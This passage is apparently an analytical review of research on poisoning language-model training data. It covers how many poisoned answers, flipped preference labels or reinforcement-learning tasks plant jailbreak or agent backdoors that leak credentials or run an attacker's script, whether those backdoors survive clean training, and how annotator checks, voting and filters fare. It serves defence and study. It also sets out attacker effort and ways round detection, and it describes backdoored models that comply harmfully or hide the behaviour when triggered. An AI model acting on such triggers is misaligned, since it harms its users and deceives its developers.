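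The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant when only the amount of data changes, but changing the learning rate had a much larger effect. On GPT-3.5 with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the learning-rate setting was cut from 16 to 1. The simple calculation predicts an increase, since a smaller step reduces the effect of each poisoned example. A developer may therefore gain more protection by lowering the learning rate than by using a hundred times more data, although a lower rate also slows the learning of everything else.

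### Which clean data grew?

The fine-tuning result has a gap that matters for safety training, because Souly and colleagues never varied the share of poisoned data among the examples that showed how to treat a harmful request. They always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so half of those examples were poisoned. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless examples.

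A developer's real safety data might include thousands of refusals, which are the clean examples most likely to counteract a jailbreak backdoor because they share everything with the poisoned examples except the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues' experiment combined 90 poisoned examples with 4,410 honest refusals, and the model still complied more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. This suggests that honest refusals don't offer much protection, but confirming it would take a test that keeps the poisoned examples at 90 while increasing the number of refusals.

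*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) used the same matched design and so leaves the same gap. Its threat model includes contractors and annotators. The poisoned examples contained no harmful answers, only a one-word agreement to a harmful request, yet two Llama models wrote harmful answers to new requests that contained the trigger. The rate of agreement approached 100% with more than about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of one billion and eight billion parameters. The rate of harmful answers reached about 80% at most and was on average five times as high with the trigger as without it. GPT-3.5 mostly gave the one-word agreement and stopped there, so enough poisoned examples to make a model agree were not always enough to make it write harmful answers.

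Earlier evidence pointed to similar numbers. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make T5, a Google language model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But none of the post-training studies that Souly and colleagues surveyed, including this one, tested how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it was unclear whether the attack depended on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data.

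### Harder behaviours need more poison

Fifty examples are enough to teach a model to comply, or to switch language. A backdoor that makes an AI agent take a harmful action may require many more. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year, while otherwise doing the work the user had asked for. The attacker they study controls the training and publishes the whole model, unlike an annotator. The study is still useful for comparing the effects of number and share, because they varied the poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs of a four-billion-parameter model.

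They counted a backdoor as planted if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when the 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. It showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by share instead of number. However, the clean data only ranged from 795 to 3,181 examples, a much narrower range than the hundredfold one Souly and colleagues tested.

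Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data and settings but different random seeds ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. An annotator gets only one attempt, so a sensible attacker would supply much more poisoned data than the minimum.

The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. A larger clean dataset helped keep the harmful behaviour tied to its trigger, which is what an attacker wants.

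*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a result less favourable to attackers. With 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training. The experiment used a single random seed, and the low figure could mean either that the model never learned the behaviour well or that post-training weakened it. This result is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would plant any behaviour an attacker chooses.

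### When more clean data strengthens the attack

In some experiments, adding clean data strengthened the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user with a particular name asked for a bird species and received an archaic name from a nineteenth-century book. They then asked the models unrelated questions under the same user name. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answered like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 clean examples in which other users received current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. It stayed low for other user names.

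They propose a simple explanation. A model that sees only poisoned examples can credit the odd answers either to the task of naming birds or to the trigger, and the data tells it only that

task effect + trigger effect = 1

Training tends to favour the task as the explanation, so nothing much happens when the trigger appears in a different kind of question. Clean examples of the same task, with no trigger and no odd answer, add a second fact:

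task effect = 0

The trigger must then account for all of the attacker's behaviour. Each clean example raises the odds of that behaviour on triggered prompts instead of lowering them, which would make b negative in the earlier calculation.

The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained two models on 970 examples each, including examples of cheating a grading test under a special instruction. Under that instruction, the model trained only on poisoned data had a 6.7% rate of broader misbehaviour. The rate was 15.7% for the model whose data was only one-fifth poisoned, even though it had seen fewer poisoned examples.

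A very small number of poisoned examples can still be too few. In a version of the bird experiment on Google's Gemma model, 100 poisoned examples among the same total produced the old-fashioned manner only 7.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for 600. Clean examples that closely matched the poisoned task strengthened the effect most, while unrelated clean instructions weakened it. The data in an expert project looks more like the closely matched examples, because many people do the same kind of task in the same format.

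### Poisoned tasks instead of poisoned answers

Vendors that sell reinforcement learning tasks need a separate answer, because the person who writes a task doesn't write the model's response. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports that about 200 poisoned tasks can plant a jailbreak, whatever the size of the dataset. Each poisoned task pairs a checkable problem with a harmful request, so that the model tends to earn the reward when it complies and lose it when it refuses. The attack doesn't change the checking program.

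The claim about dataset size is broader than the evidence supports. The three main training sets held 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science questions, so the poisoned share ranged only from about 1.5% to 2.4%. In a more convincing comparison, reducing the poisoned share from 100% to 2.4% made no real difference to Llama 3 8B's success rate, which was 74.0% after training on the 200 poisoned mathematics tasks alone and 75.7% when 8,000 clean problems were added.

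These rates count a request as successful if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, so they overstate how often a single attempt succeeds. If every request and attempt had the same chance of success, 75.7% would correspond to about 16% per attempt, and the untouched model's 9.0% to about 1%. That is still a large increase, but the trigger would fail on most attempts.

The 200 poisoned tasks gave the model 8,000 chances to learn, because it wrote eight answers per task in each of five passes through the data. The researchers had also generated a larger pool of tasks and used other open models to select the 200 most likely to work. When they skipped the step of confirming harmful answers on those models, success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. A contractor would need the skill and time to do this selection. At an assumed four finished tasks a day, 200 would take 50 working days.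 The researchers acknowledge that their triggers are long instructions, which makes them easier to spot than a single odd word.

In the paper's comparison of training methods, SFT needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 RLVR tasks, and RLHF was the hardest to attack. But those runs used only poisoned data, and Clarke and colleagues' results show that poison can look much weaker without clean data than it would in a real mixture. The ranking of methods agrees with the exploration argument but isn't strong independent support for it.

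### The contrary sign in RLHF

Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. Their attack with 3% poisoning and two passes over the data was still weaker than one with 5% poisoning and a single pass, even though the two-pass attack used more triggered prompts, counting repeats.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of share from the effect of number, because the weaker attack had less of both. The 3% dataset contained about 1,275 distinct false labels, and the 5% dataset about 2,125. The 3% dataset also corrupted its reward model less thoroughly, and a second pass of PPO repeats the prompts without changing the reward model that scores the answers. The result does show that repeating triggered prompts is a poor substitute for more false labels.

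Still, the share may matter more in PPO than in SFT. If safe training on ordinary prompts also suppresses harmful answers on triggered ones, b is larger. This suppression would also worsen the exploration problem, because a longer stretch of safe training between triggered prompts would leave PPO with fewer harmful answers to reward. The reward model, however, learns directly from the labels, as in SFT, so a fixed number of flipped labels may be enough to corrupt it even if the attack fails on the final model.

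### What would settle it for preference labels

An experiment on preference labels would have to vary the number of false labels and the size of the dataset separately. Wang and colleagues' public safety dataset, with about 330,000 comparisons, is large enough for a first attempt. Researchers could flip 2,125 labels on triggered prompts in a sample of 42,500 comparisons (5%), then flip the same 2,125 in the full dataset (0.64%). If both final models had the backdoor, that would show that the number of false labels matters rather than their share, and the attack would take one person 71 working days at the assumed rate. If the full dataset needed 16,500 flips, which is also 5%, the attack would take the same person 550 working days.

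The design would have to avoid the gaps in the existing studies. The added comparisons should come in two versions, one about unrelated subjects and one about harmful requests with honest labels, since only the second directly opposes the backdoor. The SFT data should be clean, so that any effect comes from the labels. The number of triggered prompts in PPO should stay the same as the dataset grows, because otherwise the effect of a change in exploration could be mistaken for a change in the labels' effect. Each combination needs several random seeds, because Pallakonda and colleagues' results varied widely near the threshold.

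Researchers should also report results for the reward model and the final model separately, and repeat the test with DPO, which has no exploration problem. It is quite possible that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples for the reward model and DPO, but on something closer to their share for PPO. A developer's exposure to a single annotator would then depend more on its training algorithm than on how many labels it buys.

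## Does a backdoor survive the training that follows?

Most experiments on how many poisoned examples a backdoor requires test the model soon after it has trained on them, but developers keep training the model, often on data from other people. A backdoor introduced through the written answers therefore has to survive any later training on clean data.

Evidence on whether a backdoor survives later training is mixed. Sanderson and colleagues planted one with 90 written answers, and clean preference training then cut its success rate to almost zero. Other researchers have planted backdoors that remained nearly as effective after several stages of clean training.

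### Clean preference labels after poisoned answers

Before any further training, the 90 poisoned answers (2% of the refusal examples) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. The researchers then trained the models on clean preference labels from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using DPO in some runs and a reward model with PPO in others. Compliance with triggered requests fell to near zero at every model size tested, up to eight billion parameters. Adding more poison to the SFT data didn't preserve the backdoor. On the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, clean DPO reduced the success rate to 0% even when the attacker had corrupted 180 refusal examples (4%).

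The trigger was a sentence the researchers added to prompts, so it presumably never appeared in the clean preference data. That data did include thousands of harmful requests, each with a safer and a less safe answer. Preference training therefore discouraged the behaviour the backdoor needed, on prompts that differed from the triggered ones mainly in lacking the trigger sentence.

Sanderson and colleagues next flipped some of the preference labels as well, using the same trigger. These are the success rates after DPO on Qwen3 1.7B. The counts assume about 42,500 comparisons.

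| Poisoned SFT answers | Flipped preference labels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 (4% of refusals) | None | 0% |
| None | About 640 (1.5%) | 92.8% |
| None | About 850 (2%) | 100% |
| 90 (2% of refusals) | About 210 (0.5%) | 60.8% |
| About 22 (0.5% of refusals) | About 425 (1%) | 100% |

They call the two kinds of poison additive and compare attacks by adding the percentages, so 0.5% and 1% make a budget of 1.5%. But the percentages are shares of different datasets, one more than nine times the size of the other, so counting items is more informative. With about 22 written answers, the attacker could flip over 200 fewer labels and still reach a higher success rate. But 90 answers could not make up for cutting the flipped labels to 210, so the attack depended mostly on the preference labels.

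With PPO, the attack needed poison in both stages, as expected from the exploration argument. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the attack even when the attacker poisoned the SFT data and flipped 10% of the preference labels.

### Switched off or removed?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that a little poison in the second stage restores a high success rate. The timing of the poisoning weakens this inference. The preference labels in those runs already contained poison when the second stage began, so the runs don't show a backdoor being deactivated and then restored. The flipped labels may have protected a backdoor that clean labels would have destroyed.

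To show that new poison can revive a backdoor, researchers would have to finish the clean training, confirm that the trigger no longer works, and only then add the poison. One of their experiments roughly follows this order, with a clean DPO stage between the poisoned SFT and a PPO stage whose reward model was trained with 5% of labels flipped. On both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, PPO with this reward model did not restore the SFT backdoor, although the same kind of poisoning had worked when PPO followed SFT directly. The researchers describe the clean DPO stage as a filter, but a backdoor introduced during DPO persisted into PPO.

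This result is evidence against their own interpretation, but it isn't decisive, because PPO can strengthen only the answers that a model still gives. If clean DPO had made harmful answers to triggered prompts very rare, the backdoor would have remained, but PPO could not have strengthened it.

The measurements can't rule out a rare backdoor either. The researchers tested about 250 triggered requests. Even if a model had refused all of them, its true success rate could have been as high as 1.2% (the usual 95% upper limit for zero successes in 250 attempts). At a rate of 1%, someone who made 32 attempts would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding at least once.

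Their experiment with two independent attackers gives some support to the deactivation reading. The SFT attacker had poisoned 1% of the refusal examples and the DPO attacker had flipped 1% of the DPO labels, each with a different trigger. A clean reward model then scored Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, −5.23 with the DPO attacker's trigger, and 0.44 with the SFT attacker's. The SFT trigger still made the answers slightly worse, although no DPO label had reinforced it. The DPO attacker's labels may have made the model more responsive to odd additions to a prompt in general.

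A model can also continue to recognize a trigger after it stops acting on it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained agents built on Qwen3-8B to acknowledge a trigger with a set phrase and then do something harmful, such as delete a file or transfer money. In three models, further training stopped the harmful action, but the models still wrote the phrase every time. In another, the action stopped and the answer looked normal, but the model's middle layers still contained traces of the trigger. Because the researchers taught the phrase deliberately, recognition and action may be easier to separate in these models than in an ordinary backdoor.

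Measuring how quickly the cleaned model relearns the backdoor would test Sanderson and colleagues' claim more directly. Researchers could train the cleaned model and a model that had never seen poison on the same few triggered examples, and count how many each needed to learn the backdoor. If the cleaned model needs five examples and the other needs 30, some of the backdoor survived the clean training. If both need 30, the clean training removed it for an attacker's purposes.

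### Backdoors that came through

The idea that safety training might fail to remove a backdoor comes in large part from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. They then applied the safety training of the time: SFT, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on prompts found to make it misbehave. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

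In one configuration, the rate of insecure code rose slightly after PPO safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger and colleagues discussed random noise and a general improvement in the model's coding ability as possible explanations.

*Sleeper Agents* studied what happens when a model already has a firmly planted backdoor, and left open how an attacker would plant it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pointed out that *Sleeper Agents* poisoned its models in a separate fine-tuning stage, with large amounts of malicious data. An annotator has far less control over training.

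Zhang and colleagues put their poison into pretraining instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to seven billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. They tried four behaviours in separate models:

- Gibberish after a trigger persisted almost perfectly, in up to 100% of answers. It also persisted when the poison was only 0.001% of the tokens.
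- Repeating the user's private prompt after a trigger persisted too. Models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of the prompt than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
- A bias towards one product or one false fact, with no trigger at all, persisted as a shift in which answer the model considered more likely.
- Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably persist. The trigger still changed the answers, which often became incoherent.

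They counted an attack as persistent if it had a measurable effect compared with a clean model, which is a much lower bar than a high success rate.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extended the test to agents that run commands on a user's computer. The researchers trained Qwen3 models from scratch, again with 0.1% of 100 billion tokens poisoned, then put them through clean SFT, DPO and RLVR. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. With file paths containing a certain company's name as the trigger, it came through the clean training almost unchanged:

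| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Single attempts after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

In the first three percentage columns, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The last column gives the share of individual attempts that produced it. All percentages are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate after RLVR ranged from 24% to 84%.

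A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger. On the largest model, it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of prompts, and in 1.8% of single attempts. At the single-attempt rate, a test like Sanderson and colleagues', with one answer to each of 250 prompts, would produce four or five successes, which a reader might well call near zero. Some of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from how they measure success, but not all of it, because the file-path backdoor worked in half of single attempts.

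The form of the poison also made a large difference. The successful documents stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger calls for the command. When the poison was sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the largest model's rate over 32 attempts was 3.2% for file paths and zero for the rare string. An annotator who writes example answers produces sample conversations, which were the weaker poison here. But the annotator's examples would be in the format the finished model uses, which the pretraining attacker had to guess.

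Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor inserted after pretraining. Their attacker supplies the whole starting model, which leaks a user's stored credentials when a piece of code contains a trigger. Before the developer's training began, the backdoor worked on all 100 test cases. After clean SFT on 5,000 records of agents solving programming tasks, it worked on 8, 20 and 7 cases for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks, it worked on 7, 20 and 8. A change of one case in 100 is noise, so this second stage neither removed nor strengthened the backdoor.

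The 30-billion-parameter result needs some caution because planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark problems the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer would surely investigate a drop that large.

### What decides whether a backdoor lasts

| Study | Behaviour | How the poison entered | Clean training afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | 22 to 180 SFT answers | DPO or PPO on safety preferences | Near zero |
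| Zhang and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | 100 million pretraining tokens | SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety | No measurable effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 million pretraining tokens | SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety | Up to 100% |
| *Agentic Backdoors* | Running a malicious command | 100 million pretraining tokens | SFT, DPO on safety preferences, RLVR on shell tasks | 0.7% to 51% of single attempts, with file paths |
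| Zhan and colleagues | Leaking credentials | 2,345 pairs of examples, before release | SFT and reinforcement learning on programming | 7% to 20% |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Writing insecure code | A separate fine-tuning stage | Safety training of several kinds | Persisted, most in the largest models |

**Exposure to the trigger** can't explain the differences in this table, because ordinary clean training isn't designed to show a model its trigger. Later training that does include the trigger is very effective at removing the backdoor's behavior. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor in models that already had one, then trained them to answer normally when the second trigger appeared. This eliminated the second backdoor's harmful action in 37 of 40 runs and left it with a success rate of 1% or 2% in the other three.

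Similar triggers interfere with each other as well. Planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time, and when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original never survived intact. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because an ordinary trigger draws less suspicion but honest data is more likely to contain something like it.

**Overlap between the later training data and the backdoor's behaviour** fits the results better. HH-RLHF is about harmful requests, and training on it removed or prevented compliance with them in both studies that tested this behaviour. Safety data from the same source had little effect on backdoors that produced gibberish or a malicious shell command, which the data hardly covers. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence because it used the same models, amount of poison and clean training for every behaviour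 with a trigger. However, they suggest that the jailbreak may instead have failed because their briefly trained models were too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request.

There are exceptions. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* directly targeted bad behaviour and still failed to remove it. In *Agentic Backdoors*, about half of the main SFT data taught the model to use a terminal, which is related to the malicious command. That stage may have weakened the backdoor, but researchers couldn't measure the backdoor's strength beforehand because the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the chat format.

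Reinforcement learning on tasks seems especially unlikely to remove a backdoor. The exploration problem that makes it hard for such training to plant a rare behaviour also makes it hard to punish one. If no training task contains the trigger, the model never sends the credentials or runs the script, so it never loses a reward for it. Zhan and colleagues note that Boisvert and colleagues (2025) had found the same in other agents, whose performance on tasks improved while the backdoor did not change.

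**Strength at the start** affects how well a backdoor survives, and backdoors with nearly the same success rate can differ greatly in strength. Suppose clean training lowers the log-odds of the attacker's behaviour on triggered prompts by 6. A backdoor that worked 90% of the time would then work 2% of the time, while one that started at 99.9% would fall to 71%, and one that started at 99.99% would fall to 96%. Before that training, the last two would look the same in a test on 100 prompts.

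Zhan and colleagues measured strength with the backdoor's loss, which falls as the attacker's output becomes more probable. For one small step of clean training they give the approximation

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η · (g_backdoor · g_clean)

where η is the learning rate and each g is a gradient, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would raise that loss fastest. The product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and a clean step then strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the clean step weakens it. The product measures, for a real network, what the quantity b stood for in the calculation about clean examples, with the sign reversed.

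In the experiments, the weakest versions of the backdoor kept a 23% success rate after clean supervised fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. A method that increased the backdoor's strength and made the product slightly positive raised the final success rate in the seven-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%. The method requires control of the model's parameters, so a company that publishes models could use it but an annotator could not.

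**The number of examples** probably affects survival by changing how strong the backdoor is. Sanderson and colleagues' attacker had at most 180 SFT answers. Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 pairs, and the 0.1% of tokens in *Agentic Backdoors* came to roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the malicious command never appeared after post-training in any of the five configurations the researchers tried. The counts in the previous section, such as the 30 or so poisoned answers for 80% success on Llama, are for backdoors that had not yet gone through any later training, so an attacker who expects clean training afterwards may need many more.

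The studies show no consistent effect of **model size**. Backdoor success rose steeply with size in *Agentic Backdoors* and *Sleeper Agents*. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase only for prompt repetition, and Zhan and colleagues' largest model kept less of its backdoor than their mid-sized one. All the models whose size is public are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

**The stage at which poison enters** varies across these studies along with many other factors, so they can't isolate its effect. Poison can survive even when it enters early, and the backdoors that survived most completely entered in pretraining. Poison that enters late has the advantage that less clean data follows it, which may be the only reason the DPO poison outlasted the SFT poison in Sanderson and colleagues' three-stage runs.

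### When a vendor serves more than one stage

Vendors such as Mercor and Surge AI sell several inputs to post-training, so one company may supply both the example answers and the preference labels for the same model. A dishonest person there could put the same trigger in both datasets, acting as a single adversary in Sanderson and colleagues' threat model.

The added danger from poisoning the SFT data as well depends on the algorithm. At the earlier rate of 30 comparisons and four written answers a day, one person would need about 20 working days for the mixed attack against DPO and 21 for an attack that only flips 1.5% of the labels. Access to the SFT data raises the success rate but hardly changes the effort. Against PPO, flipping 5% of the labels would take 71 days and achieve almost nothing, but another six days spent on 22 poisoned answers could produce a working backdoor in the larger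 models.

Splitting the stages between two vendors helps against attackers who don't know each other and use different triggers, at least under PPO. After DPO, the trigger in the preference labels still worked, because that attack doesn't depend on poisoned data in the other stage. Splitting the stages also doesn't protect against a state with people at both vendors, or a freelancer who signs up with both.

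Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the way each attack looks negligible when researchers test it alone. A developer can't run that test on a vendor's data, because it requires the trigger. The illusion can lead developers to underestimate risk. A developer might read that flipping 5% of labels did no harm under PPO and decide to tolerate a few percent of doubtful labels, without knowing whether the same people had also written some of its SFT answers.

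The supplier of the starting model is also part of the supply chain. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 on the open model Kimi K2.5. Nobody has reported a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, but a developer in Cursor's position starts with whatever the original training left in the model, including any backdoor, and then adds data from its own vendors.

A developer could let only trusted people supply the data for one stage and rely on that stage as a filter, like the clean DPO stage in the three-stage experiment. But the developer would have to choose the data without knowing which behaviour the attacker had planted. Trusted safety labels would have stopped the jailbreak that entered through 90 SFT answers. In *Agentic Backdoors*, however, DPO on more than 9,000 clean safety comparisons lowered the largest model's rate of running the attacker's script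 by less than one percentage point.

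## Can checks on annotators and labels catch the poison?

Training on clean data removes some backdoors but leaves others almost intact, so it is better to keep poisoned examples out of the dataset. Vendors and developers can check annotators, compare their labels, filter the results and choose a training method that tolerates errors. Most of these methods work well against careless annotators, but a saboteur who does honest work on everything except the triggered examples is much harder to catch.

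### Checks on each person

An identity check matches applicants to their documents, and a good one does so again when they log in. It helps against poisoning mainly by limiting each person to one account. If 40 annotators split Rando and Tramèr's dataset equally, each would label about 1,060 comparisons. Two accounts would then have to falsify all their labels to reach the 5% the attack needed, which would be easy to spot. Twenty accounts that each falsified a tenth of their labels would be much harder to spot, but a strict identity check makes it difficult for one person to run that many. The check does not stop a qualified attacker who applies under their own name.

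Vendors can also mix in test questions whose answers they know, and drop annotators who get too many wrong. If 53 of an annotator's 1,060 comparisons (5%) are tests, someone who clicks at random fails about 26 of them, and someone who falsifies a random fifth of their labels fails about 11. But a saboteur who falsifies labels only on triggered prompts fails none, because the vendor doesn't know the trigger and so can't put it in a test. A saboteur who writes their own prompts also knows that those prompts aren't tests.

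Test questions cost more for expert work, since another expert has to settle the answer first.

### Voting

If 5% of a large pool of annotators is malicious and three chosen at random decide each item by majority vote, exactly two of the three are malicious on 0.71% of items (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) and all three on 0.01% (0.05³). Malicious annotators therefore win the vote on about 0.7% of items, compared with 5% if one annotator judged each item.

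| Malicious share of the pool | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

In a set of 42,500 comparisons, 0.7% is about 308 false labels, but saboteurs who face a random vote can't choose which items those labels fall on. The 212 false labels that badly damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model were all on prompts with the trigger. If saboteurs put the trigger into 2,125 prompts and three random people judge each one, the saboteurs win about 15 of those votes. The other 2,110 triggered prompts get honest labels, which train the reward model to ignore the trigger.

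This calculation assumes that honest people never make mistakes. If we treat every comparison as equally hard and every error as independent, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers means each person picks the worse answer about 16% of the time. One saboteur voting with two honest people then succeeds on 30% of items, because that is how often at least one of the other two also picks the worse answer. With 5% of the pool malicious, the share of wrong results rises from 7.2% to 10.9%, so honest mistakes could account for about two thirds of them. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and honest people presumably agree more often when one answer is plainly dangerous.

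The attack fails even at 10.9%, provided the vote is random. The formula for mixed labels given earlier still gives the better answer a lead of about 2.1 points on triggered prompts. A fully poisoned slice would have reversed the ranking.

Voting gives no protection when only one person judges each item, and vendors have a reason to work that way because it costs less. At 30 comparisons a day, collecting one vote on each of 42,500 items takes 1,417 working days, while collecting three takes 4,250. Voting often doesn't work for written answers, because three doctors who answer the same question will write three different answers, all of which may be good.

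The protection also depends on who assigns the work. If two of a project's 20 specialists collude, a random group of three will include both of them on 1.6% of items. But if specialists can choose their tasks from a queue, the two can pick the same items and outvote the third specialist every time. A vendor can prevent this by assigning tasks itself and hiding who else has each one, unless a saboteur works on the assignment system.

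An intruder who changes labels after the vote doesn't need to outvote the annotators. Their agreement will look normal, because they did agree, and the false label appears only in the finished file.

### Scoring each annotator

A simple vote counts everyone equally. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each observer is wrong without knowing the right answers. In its simplest form, the method starts from the majority's answers and counts how often each person matches them. It then retakes the vote, giving more weight to the people who matched most, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If each person has a single reliability η, the chance that their label is right, the best weight is log(η / (1 − η)). With these weights, one person who is right 95% of the time outvotes seven people who are each right 60% of the time.

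Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapted this idea to preference training, where a second or third opinion is often missing. The model in training takes the place of the other judges. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. The estimated chance that the label is right is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If an annotator is 90% reliable and the model gives their label a probability of 73%, the label has a 96% chance of being right. If the model gives it only 5%, the chance falls to 32%, and training pushes the model mostly toward the other answer. The annotator's new reliability is the average of this chance, w, over all their labels.

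On MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 human annotators, this method raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on a standard test of helpful answers from 39.3% with ordinary DPO to 44.4%. When Cao and colleagues added random errors to one simulated annotator's labels, the method's estimate of that annotator's reliability fell closely in line with the true value. They didn't test the method against a backdoor trigger.

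A reliability score can expose a lone saboteur. An annotator who falsifies 212 of 1,060 comparisons lowers their reliability from about 84% to 70%, which should stand out. But if ten annotators with the same workload falsify 21 each, each one's reliability falls by only 1.3 points. That drop is close to the margin of error on 1,060 labels, which is about a point, and is probably smaller than the differences among honest annotators. If an attack needs a fixed number of false labels, a larger dataset makes the saboteurs harder to detect, because the false labels are a smaller part of each person's work.

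Cao and colleagues' method also depends on the probabilities the model assigns. A model with good safety training gives a harmful answer a low probability at first, so the method would treat a label that prefers it as unreliable. If the model learns the exception for triggered prompts anyway, p rises and the method begins to treat the same false labels as reliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to rely on wrong labels. The classic version has a similar weakness on a small project, because colluding annotators who form a majority agree with each other and earn high scores.

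### Separating writers from judges

Rando and Tramèr, whose attacker both writes the prompt and judges the answers, suggest in a footnote that a different person could do the judging, and add that Anthropic's researchers hadn't explored this because a single annotator gave good results. The suggestion deserves more than a footnote. With 5% of the pool malicious, and ignoring honest mistakes, these are the shares of a saboteur's triggered prompts that would get a false label:

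| Who judges the prompt | False labels on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| The saboteur who wrote it | 100% |
| The saboteur and two random people | 9.75% |
| One random person | 5% |
| Three random people | 0.7% |

Having one other person judge the prompt in place of its writer gives better protection than adding two people to a vote that includes the writer, and it needs no additional labels. Each triggered prompt that an honest person judges is also evidence that the trigger means nothing, so a saboteur who writes more of them strengthens the defence.

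The separation works less well in an open-ended conversation, where the annotator judges each reply before writing the next message. It also fails if the writer can tell a partner which items to take. Supervised fine-tuning uses written answers, so there is no separate judgement to give to someone else. A second expert can review the answer, but has to recognise what is wrong with it.

### Filters

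Requests for something dangerous are suspicious in most data but normal in safety data, because developers ask honest annotators to write prompts that draw out harmful behaviour and then choose the more harmless reply. A filter that removed harmful prompts would therefore remove the safety dataset. A label that prefers the more harmful answer is also weak evidence of poisoning, since honest people often disagree about which answer is more harmful. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that between 20% and 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent, and another 0.5% of false labels would barely change that total.

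A developer could train a reward model on trusted labels and flag every new label that contradicts it. On Rando and Tramèr's data, a clean reward model agrees with about 73% of the labels, which they consider very strong for such a difficult task. If a saboteur flipped 212 of the 42,500 labels, the filter would flag about 155 of them, along with some 11,400 unaltered labels. Only about one in 75 flagged labels would be a flipped one, and a person could not realistically investigate them all.

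The developer could instead discard everything the filter flags. That would leave 57 false labels and cut their share from 0.5% to about 0.18%, which might well be enough to stop the attack. But it would also remove more than a quarter of the dataset, including many honest judgements that the reward model got wrong.

Written answers are sometimes easier to check. Every example in the refusal set that Sanderson and colleagues poisoned should have been a refusal, so anyone who read the set, or a simple classifier, would notice 90 full answers to harmful requests. A subtle flaw in a long program would be much harder to spot, because no simple rule would detect it.

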